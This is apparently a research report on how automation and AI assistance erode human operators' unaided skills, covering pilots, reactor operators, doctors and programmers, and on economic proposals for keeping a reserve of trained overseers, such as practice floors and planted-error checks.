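The pilots could still handle the aircraft. In some runs they flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised this at work, yet they mostly kept to the assigned course, height and speed. They struggled more in the busy moments after abandoning a landing. In one of the hand-flown conditions, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases.

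The pilots did much worse at the mental tasks that a flight computer normally handles, such as working out their position from radio beacons and remembering what came next. All of them had learned these skills in training, but none still practised them.

| Navigation error | Pilots out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Did not set the final approach course printed on the chart | 4 |
| Misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more | 7 |
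| Descended below the published minimum height | 3 |
| Did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Only one of the 16 pilots made no navigation errors. The errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Fifteen of the pilots could still tune the radio equipment, so they had not forgotten how it worked.

Casner and colleagues also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then made instruments fail. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with another altimeter, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 pilots followed them until the warning of an imminent stall went off. Half the pilots set off that warning at least four times. Pilots who said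 they practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

About every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating, but only 5% of the time when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, and squaring it gives the share of the differences in errors that went along with differences in mind-wandering:

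0.56² ≈ 0.31, or about 30%

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight closely lose the ability to navigate it. But less able pilots might just be more prone to daydreaming. Nobody had tested these 16 pilots earlier in their careers, so the study can't prove that their skills had faded.

A 1971 experiment makes fading the more likely explanation. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight got significantly worse. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, still call aviation the best-established template for how automation affects unaided skill. The template rests on quite small experiments, but it agrees with the broader finding that mental skills fade faster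 than physical ones.

### Recent practice and precise flying

A demanding enough test can show that physical skills fade too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots make a precision landing approach by hand, using only basic instruments. The study compared captains and first officers on short-haul and long-haul routes. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month and spend most of each one on autopilot.

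The long-haul pilots flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. Pilots don't end up on long-haul routes by chance, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. But a long career didn't make up for a lack of recent practice.

This need not contradict the finding that the 747 pilots could still handle their aircraft, because the two studies used different standards. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being more than 300 feet too high. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots strayed from the ideal path, which also picks up small losses of precision. Bainbridge had predicted that fine judgement and timing would suffer most.

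### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 hit the ground short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. During the approach, one of the pilots had unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control, and the crew didn't notice in time that the aircraft was slowing down.

US accident investigators found that the crew did not properly understand the automation, failed to monitor their speed and did not abandon the landing correctly. The pilots had several of Bainbridge's problems at once, because they expected the automation to do something it was no longer doing and then had to recover by hand with very little time. More practice at hand-flying might have helped them recover, but they also needed to understand the automatic system better.

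Monitoring errors were common in accidents long before this one. A 1994 review by the same investigators found them in 31 of 37 US airline accidents. The review doesn't show how often poor monitoring leads to an accident, since pilots on safe flights may make many of the same errors.

### Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days

US airline pilots may not fly passengers unless they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, during the previous 90 days. This rule was still in force in July 2026, according to *Pilot qualification* in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations.

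A pilot who misses the deadline has to make three more takeoffs and landings supervised by a check pilot. These must include a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and a landing from an instrument approach at the lowest permitted visibility. The check pilot can demand further manoeuvres before certifying the pilot as fit to fly.

This minimum practice requirement is easy to meet because landings in a simulator count. Long-haul relief pilots, who take over during the cruise and seldom land the aircraft, routinely make their landings in a simulator, according to FLYING Magazine's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*. Many domestic pilots did the same during the pandemic, so they could stay qualified even when airlines had little flying for them.

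But the rule covers only a small part of the job. It sets no minimum time for flying by hand between takeoff and landing, and it does not require pilots to navigate without the computer or diagnose a false reading. The 747 pilots had the most trouble with these last two skills.

### A regulator without the numbers

The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the Federal Aviation Administration could not tell how often airline pilots flew manually. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide data to check this. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

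In 2013 the agency had encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but it never found out whether they did. Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One told pilots to hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments, but said its pilots rarely or never flew in such environments. An examiner told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during their tests, to reduce the risk of a mistake.

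Pilots' own accounts of how much they fly by hand are a poor substitute for records. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When tested with only basic instruments, their average scores on different manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, below the 4 needed to meet the official standard.

In 2019, the government began requiring airlines to train pilots to fly arrivals and departures manually, recover from a stall, and handle the loss of reliable airspeed readings, which had fooled 15 of the 16 pilots in the NASA simulator. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) also advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights, but does not require it.

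Later research paid for by the agency suggests the 90-day rule misses some important weaknesses. Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, tested eight pilots who met the rule, eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight away for 12 to 24 months. On a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles, half of the 24 pilots had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while it waits. Those who met the rule were no better at this than the others.

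The pilots' knowledge of the terrain around Phoenix held up better than their knowledge of how the autopilot and flight computer interact, which seemed especially likely to fade. That is worrying because an overseer needs to understand the automation as well as be able to work without it. With only eight people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from recent flying, so it doesn't show that the rule is useless.

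Experienced pilots are still unhappy about automation's effect on manual flying. In October 2026, The New Indian Express' *'Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills': Captain Mohan Ranganathan* (2026) gave the view of one former Boeing instructor. He may well be right, but only regular tests of unaided flying could show how widespread the problem is.

### How reactor operators stay qualified

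Reactor operators must put in much more time. To keep an active licence at a US power reactor, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter, according to the eCFR. That is a minimum of 56 or 60 hours a quarter, or 224 to 240 hours a year. The minimum for research and other non-power reactors is four hours a quarter.

An operator who falls short of the minimum shift work must complete 40 hours of it under supervision before resuming the job. As Gan and Gan explain, every licence holder must also pass an operating test each year and practise handling specified abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary. The minimum keeps operators familiar with the plant, and the exercises prepare them for failures that almost never happen on an ordinary shift.

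Getting a licence is difficult. After 18 months to two years of training, candidates need a medical examination and have to pass a written exam and an operating test. The job typically pays more than $100,000 a year. Each licence is for a particular plant, so operators who move usually have to qualify again. This probably helps plants keep their staff, but it also means a plant with a shortage can't simply borrow operators from another.

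In October 2024, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a new framework for advanced reactors that included a simpler type of licence for operators at plants that could stay safe without any human action. This makes sense if the designers are right about the plant, but otherwise the staff would have had less preparation for a failure than today's operators get.

### What a practice floor guarantees

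| | Airline pilots | Reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter |
| Can a simulator count? | Yes | No, operators must work real shifts |
| Return after a lapse | Three supervised takeoffs and landings | 40 supervised hours |
| Main gap | Little about navigation or diagnosing faults | Shifts may be uneventful |

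The pilots' rule requires specific actions, which ensures that pilots have done those recently, but they may neglect everything else. Operators must instead work 56 hours, which keeps them up to date with the plant and their colleagues, though they may spend all of that time watching steady readings.

Neither rule alone measures how well a person performs. Tests do, but people can prepare for events they expect to be tested on. The inspector general's report cites a 2013 NASA study in which pilots had practised emergencies in a predictable form, and their responses did not carry over well to more realistic conditions. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, not just set responses.

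Infrastructure overseers would probably need elements of both systems. A reactor can shut itself down within seconds, which gives its operators time to think. An aircraft in flight can't simply stop, and neither can a power grid. A grid dispatcher therefore needs regular shifts to know the current state of the network, and frequent practice at stabilising it quickly by hand.

### The cost of keeping many people in practice

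A minimum practice requirement becomes more expensive when people work fewer hours, because more operators are needed and each must be trained and tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every operator spends 200 hours a year on exercises and tests, on top of their time at the desk. A desk staffed day and night needs 8,760 hours of cover a year, however few hours each operator works.

| Desk hours per person per year | People needed | Training hours per year for the desk |
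|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 5.5 | 1,100 |
| 700 | 12.5 | 2,500 |
| 240 | 36.5 | 7,300 |

If everyone worked only the 240-hour minimum, training them all would take almost as many hours as the desk needs to be staffed. The volunteers described earlier, who give 250 hours a year each, would just meet the reactor operators' minimum if they worked full 12-hour shifts, but they would need a great deal of training for the hours they worked.

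The table also shows that one desk can give at most about 36 people the required 12-hour shifts, however many want to stay qualified. Simulator time doesn't depend on the number of real shifts, so an employer who wanted a larger reserve would have to count it toward the requirement, as airlines do.

### Would the rules work if few people needed the job?

Minimum practice requirements work partly because pilots and operators who don't meet them can't work and lose a good salary. If they had enough to live on without working, some might let a qualification lapse after a long holiday and never renew it. Forty supervised hours may be enough to deter someone who is undecided about returning, even if it is not much for someone who wants to.

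A shortage would also put pressure on the regulator to relax limits on working hours. In spring 2020, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let six nuclear plants put staff on 12-hour shifts for up to two weeks, according to *New Rules for Nuclear Plant Workers*. Under the normal rules, people working shifts that long get two to three days off a week. The change was a temporary response to the pandemic, but a permanent shortage would tempt regulators to relax the limits for longer, and perhaps to lower the minimum practice requirement too.

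But practice might help keep people in the job. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual. She saw this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. A difficult exercise challenges overseers and shows them how they did, which quiet monitoring rarely does. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator where that would be too risky.

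Requiring a minimum amount of practice also can't preserve skills that people never had. Casner and colleagues warn that their fairly reassuring results on aircraft handling apply to pilots who mastered it early in their careers, and might not hold if airlines trained new pilots differently. If people who had learned to run a system by hand retired earlier because work was optional, their successors would need far more than seven shifts a quarter to reach the same standard. They would first need a long period of running the system themselves, on a simulator or with the automation switched off, and an employer willing to pay for it.

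## Doctors and programmers using AI: loss of unaided skill

Future overseers will mostly learn the job while using AI, and many experienced professionals already use it every day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI weakens the abilities people need to supervise it, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Most of the direct evidence comes from doctors and programmers, and is newer and more limited than the evidence on pilots.

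People who have used AI may do worse without it for three reasons. Experts may lose a skill because they no longer practise it. Newcomers may never gain it, because AI does the work they would have learned from. And people at any level may try less hard once they are used to having help, even if they could still do the task. An employer needs to know which of these is happening. An expert who is out of practice needs a refresher course and a newcomer needs full training, but someone who has been trying less hard may recover as soon as they know they won't have help.

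### Colonoscopies at four Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics installed an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It turned on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before installation with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The same 19 doctors did both sets. Each had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

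The doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six patients in every 100, with a margin of error from about 2 to 10. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, so the doctors apparently did no better with it than they had before it was introduced. They still found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that he suspected over-reliance on the AI.

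### Lost skill, less effort or different patients?

The study compares one autumn with the following winter, so anything else that changed in between could explain the drop.

The later patients were slightly younger, for example. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients had fallen by five percentage points (an invented figure), the detection rate would have fallen by

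0.05 × (35.6 − 14.8) ≈ 1 point

A modest change in age therefore can't explain the six-point drop. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, and the drop remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. But they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come, so the groups may have differed in ways they couldn't adjust for.

The clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more people from the waiting list, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been rushing, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

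Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors had probably not lost much skill. They still did at least 648 unaided examinations in those three months, at most 18% fewer than before, which is a small loss of practice for people with decades of experience. They seem more likely to have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them. In a separate experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when they had AI. The Polish study may be better evidence of reduced effort than of lost skill, though people often cite it as proof that experts lose their skill.

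In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a third explanation, that doctors redirect their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably does one part. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals schedule regular practice with the AI off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not reach definitive conclusions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI and found only this study.

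### A follow-up in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
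|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one found in Poland.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and no AI from day to day, whereas the Norwegians knew that the AI had been permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI is removed. A temporary effect would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of skill. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American for *Is AI ruining our skills?* that nobody has yet established a way to prevent such losses.

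A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced AI. The doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline, and those who were best at detection improved faster. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

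Experts who stop doing a task altogether can forget how to do it. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system (not AI) for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Overseers who never work without AI may end up more like these accountants than like the doctors, who kept practising on AI-free days.

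### Programmers learning something new

Newcomers face a different risk, which is that they can finish a task with AI without learning from it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this on 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Most were experienced programmers who were new only to Trio.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programming tasks. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

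The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, which is probably how they learned. Finding errors is also the skill most needed to oversee AI-written software.

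Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
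| Asked one or two questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

Programmers who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI, and were slightly faster. But the groups were tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have asked better questions.

Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, points out that half the AI users spent most of their time retyping the AI's code by hand, and that the rest were 25% faster than the group without AI. He adds that someone who learns less from each task may still learn more overall by doing more tasks. A programmer who learned 75% as much per task would have to complete

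1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33

times as many, or a third more, to keep up. That could well happen in ordinary programming. It would help an overseer less, because accepting more code that already works gives no practice in finding faults.

Goedecke also objects that the assistant, GPT-4o, was already old. A better one would probably have saved more time, but Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which don't require them to think about what to ask.

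Staff who are told to practise without AI may not comply. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In the next, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by changing platforms and recording screens.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, with 1,222 Americans, on whether AI also makes people less persistent. Participants worked through a series of problems, and some had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The assistant then became unavailable without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so skipping was a sign that they didn't want to try.

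| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 354 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions again, 667 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 201 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably exaggerated. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment they screened everyone with an unaided test beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was also small enough to be due to chance in that experiment, but it was clear in the other two.

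Giving up explains only part of the lower scores. In the second experiment, the AI group attempted 90% of the final problems and solved 71%, so they got about 79% of their attempts right. The control group attempted 93% and solved 77%, so they got about 83% right. People who had used AI therefore seem to have tried less and also to have learned less from the practice problems.

As with the programmers, results varied with what people asked the AI for. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI. Again, people chose for themselves how to use it.

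These sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so the effect may wear off within the hour. Participants earned the same fee however well they did, so they had no financial reason to persist, which makes the experiments a little like optional work. But people who choose to oversee a power grid presumably care more about that work than these participants cared about fractions.

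### Are employers still hiring beginners?

Good training helps only people who can get a first job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed records from the largest US payroll company. They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while experienced workers' employment held steady.

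They updated the study in August 2026. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that a simpler measure of the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, mainly because of reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The 19% is how far employment in the exposed occupations fell behind employment in the less exposed ones, not the share of young people who lost their jobs to AI. If both groups had started at 100 and the less exposed one had grown to 110, for instance, a 19% gap would put the exposed one at about 89.

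Economists disagree about the cause. According to the update itself, the gap shrinks after adjusting for education, part of the divergence began before generative AI was widespread, and some national surveys show a smaller gap. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises studies on both sides. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at companies that adopted AI, mostly because they hired fewer juniors. But Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements for juniors and seniors in occupations exposed to AI had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. They suspect that a general hiring slowdown explains some of the apparent damage to young workers.

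An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an industry employs 400 people aged 22 to 25 and 4,000 older ones. Each year it hires 100 people aged 22 and 50 experienced people, 100 of the young workers turn 26, and 150 older workers leave. Both groups stay the same size. If the industry halves all its hiring for a year, the numbers become

Young: 400 + 50 − 100 = 350, a fall of 12.5%

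Older: 4,000 + 100 + 25 − 150 = 3,975, a fall of 0.6%

The employers treated both groups alike, but the young group shrank about 20 times as fast because people keep ageing out of it. Ageing out can't explain why exposed occupations did worse than others, unless hiring slowed more in those occupations for some other reason. In software, that reason might be higher interest rates or a correction after the pandemic hiring boom.

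Evidence from France also shows that hiring has changed more than total employment. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer people are leaving their jobs too, and total employment at companies that use AI intensively has not diverged noticeably from that at other companies.

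Managers may still want beginners for complex work. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner when the task was more complex. But they expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced staff over the next two years.

Whatever the cause, a shortage of experts would take years to show. Suppose a software team needs 20 senior engineers, each of whom stays for 20 years, so one leaves every year. If one junior in four becomes a senior after five years, the team must hire four juniors a year. If it hires 19% fewer, it gains 0.81 seniors a year instead of one. After ten years it is only one senior short, but after 25 years it is four short. Training replacements would then take another five years, and if work had become optional in the meantime, experienced people from elsewhere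 might not want the job.

Juniors who do get hired may also learn less. 冷眸 argues that AI has taken over the low-risk tasks, such as searching for information and writing first drafts, that used to help newcomers develop their judgement. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work, says in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM) that AI makes senior engineers faster but can harm younger workers, who benefit from working with senior engineers.

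These data provide little evidence about grid dispatchers or reactor operators, whose jobs are probably less exposed to AI and often require a certificate or licence. Skill loss is a more immediate concern among the people who maintain the infrastructure's software.

### Could AI train people faster?

One argument for using AI to train people is that it helps beginners a lot. In a study of customer support staff by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, an AI assistant raised the number of problems people resolved by 15% on average, and novices gained the most. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes how AI could also help new analysts by immediately giving them examples, explanations and earlier analyses that used to take months to pick up from colleagues.

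But a beginner who performs better with AI hasn't necessarily learned anything. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, and Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last. Without the AI, their detection rate stayed slightly higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between the doctors. Some of these doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest gain. Shen and Tamkin also mention a study in which consultants without a technical background could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it.

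An AI designed to teach should help people learn more than one that just answers. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. The standard version made them worse at solving problems alone, while a tutoring version avoided part of that harm. This is good evidence that the design matters, but it doesn't show that the tutor taught students more than practising without AI.

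Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't enforce limits on AI, so someone copying from AI can produce work as good as someone learning from it. Yao looked at who qualified for two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results suggest that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside their own practice and keep out those who use it instead of practising. This is encouraging because it suggests that some people reach an elite level while using AI, but Yao did not assign people to different ways of using it.

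For overseers, the most promising use of AI in training is probably in simulators. Airlines tend to rehearse a few familiar failures, and an AI instructor could vary the faults, run exercises at any hour and give hints instead of answers. But none of these studies tested such an instructor on control-room staff. Testing one should be feasible, since dedicated tutoring systems, unlike general-purpose chatbots, already record every step a learner takes, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026).

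The final test would have to be taken without AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people consistently did better on logic puzzles with AI than they later did alone. Those who had asked for its help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the AI didn't necessarily cause the gap. But an employer who looked only at the assisted scores would have overestimated what these people could do alone.

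## Proposals for keeping a reserve of trained overseers

A *reserve* is a group of trained people skilled enough to take over unaided when an automated system, or the software that checks it, fails. Most proposals for keeping one come from economic models or other fields, because hardly anyone has tested them on people who oversee AI.

### Why a careful employer may let skill run down

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff review work, such as changes to important software. An automated checker helps them but sometimes stops working. Staff lose skill unless they practise or train, and both cost money. The managers foresee this loss of skill, pay the full cost of every missed error, and choose whatever is cheapest overall.

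The table shows how many errors staff catch with three checkers. These are simulated results from the model, not measurements, and the length of a "period" is arbitrary.

| Automated checker | While it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

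With the best checker, the organisation stops routine practice entirely, because extra skill would help staff catch too few additional errors while the checker works to justify the practice. When the checker fails, staff catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people without special training would catch. They start to rebuild their skill at once, but the operators in Spain had only minutes to respond.

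The managers have not made a mistake. Over the long run, including periods when the checker is broken, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. These averages assume that the checker is broken about a fifth of the time. A real one would probably fail much less often, which would make practice look even less worthwhile.

Many employers also bear only part of the harm they cause. A blackout usually harms a city far more than it harms the power company. In the model, an organisation that uses the middle checker and bears 30% of the harm catches only 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

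In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect similar pressure throughout the economy. They argue that AI keeps making work cheaper to produce, but checking it still takes experienced people's time, so human checking becomes the bottleneck. A company that skips the checks keeps the profit and passes much of the risk to others. The theory is sweeping and mostly untested, but it fits the situation of curl's maintainers quite well.

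In the model, a legal minimum for staff skill could be fairly cheap. If the organisation with the best checker had to keep its staff good enough to catch half of all errors whenever the checker failed, its costs would rise by about 15%. They would still be a third lower than those of the organisation with the middle checker. Society could therefore have both the better checker and a usable reserve, if the model is right.

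### Measuring unaided skill

To enforce a minimum, somebody has to measure how well people detect errors without help. The number of errors they catch is not enough, because someone who flagged every case would catch them all. Gan and Gan use a standard index from psychology:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real errors a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases they flag by mistake. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 5% becomes −1.64. d' measures how well the person can tell errors from sound cases. Someone who can't tell them apart flags both equally often and scores 0.

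Suppose staff wrongly flag 5% of sound cases. Those who catch 75% of errors score

0.67 − (−1.64) = 2.31

and those who catch 21.5% score

−0.79 − (−1.64) = 0.85

People can catch more errors without becoming more skilled if they flag more cases. In the model, the second group would catch about 51% of errors if it accepted false alarms in 20% of sound cases. More false alarms might only delay releases for a software team, but on a power grid, acting on a false alarm could itself cause a failure.

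An accurate score requires many cases. With 100 errors and 100 sound cases, the margin of error is about 0.5 either way, which is small enough to tell these two groups apart but too large to detect a small decline. If an employer inserted one test error a week into an operator's work, it would take almost two years to reach 100. Simulator sessions could supply test errors faster, and an employer could combine the results of a whole team.

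### How large a reserve has to be

Training that starts after a failure comes too late for the first decisions. Gan and Gan give an example in which staff lose 10% of their capability each period and new training first helps four periods after the failure. The organisation needs a capability of at least 1 throughout. If it starts with exactly 1, it will have 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 at the next three decisions. To have enough at the last of them, it must start with

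1 / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 1 / 0.729 ≈ 1.372

or 37% more than it needs on the first day. The figures are hypothetical. A smaller reserve would do if trainees were already due to qualify, or if people kept up their skill by working through the failure.

The same calculation works for the number of staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility always needs 100 qualified operators, loses 10% of them a year, has no trainees on the way and can't add new operators until the fourth year. It must start with 137. If optional work doubled the rate of departures to 20%, it would need

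100 / (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 195

Shorter training would greatly reduce the number of operators the utility needs. If new operators could start a year after recruitment, it would need only 111 at the lower rate of departures and 125 at the higher one.

### Who gets to practise

An employer who pays for practice must also decide who gets it. In the model by Singh and colleagues, an employer whose workers cannot leave gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they have the most to learn. If workers can move freely and care strongly about what a job teaches them, the employer may instead give the most practice to its most skilled workers, to attract and keep them. If mobile workers care only a little about learning, everyone gets less practice, because a rival might hire the people the employer has trained.

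Competition for experts could leave beginners with even fewer chances to learn, and a regulator might have to reserve some practice for trainees. Nuclear plants have less of this problem because their operators' licences don't transfer to a rival's plant.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) builds on this model to calculate what share of cases people must handle themselves to keep their skill level. It assumes that they learn only from cases in which the AI fails, and lose skill when they leave cases to the AI. If they gain and lose skill at the same rate, the share is

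1 / (1 + the AI's failure rate)

which is 91% when the AI fails in 10% of cases and 99% when it fails in 1%. For radiologists, the paper puts the share at more than nine cases in ten, which would cancel most of the savings from using AI.

But a radiologist surely learns something from reading a scan that the AI would also have read correctly. If people learn half as much from cases the AI gets right as from its failures, the paper puts the required share at about 65% when the AI fails in 10% of cases and 66% when it fails in 1%. People would still need a lot of practice, but the amount would barely rise as the AI improves. Exercises with artificial faults could reduce the share further, because people would not have to wait for real failures.

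### Practice floors with planted errors

Even skilled people may become inattentive when the AI is nearly always right. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that motivating people to check an AI becomes steadily more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. An employer may then rationally choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert, or give up on human checks and accept occasional failures.

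Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this problem affects any scheme that pays people only for correct results. Ordinary spot checks don't solve it, because the AI's answer is usually right in the cases checked too. Yin, Su and Li propose planting errors and paying a bonus to people who catch them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer will check a case carefully only if this raises their expected pay by 50 cents. Under the first scheme in the table, the employer pays for every correct result. Under the second, the employer plants an error in one case in 20 and pays only when the overseer catches a planted error.

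| AI's error rate | Pay per correct result | Bonus per planted error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 | $10 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $10 |

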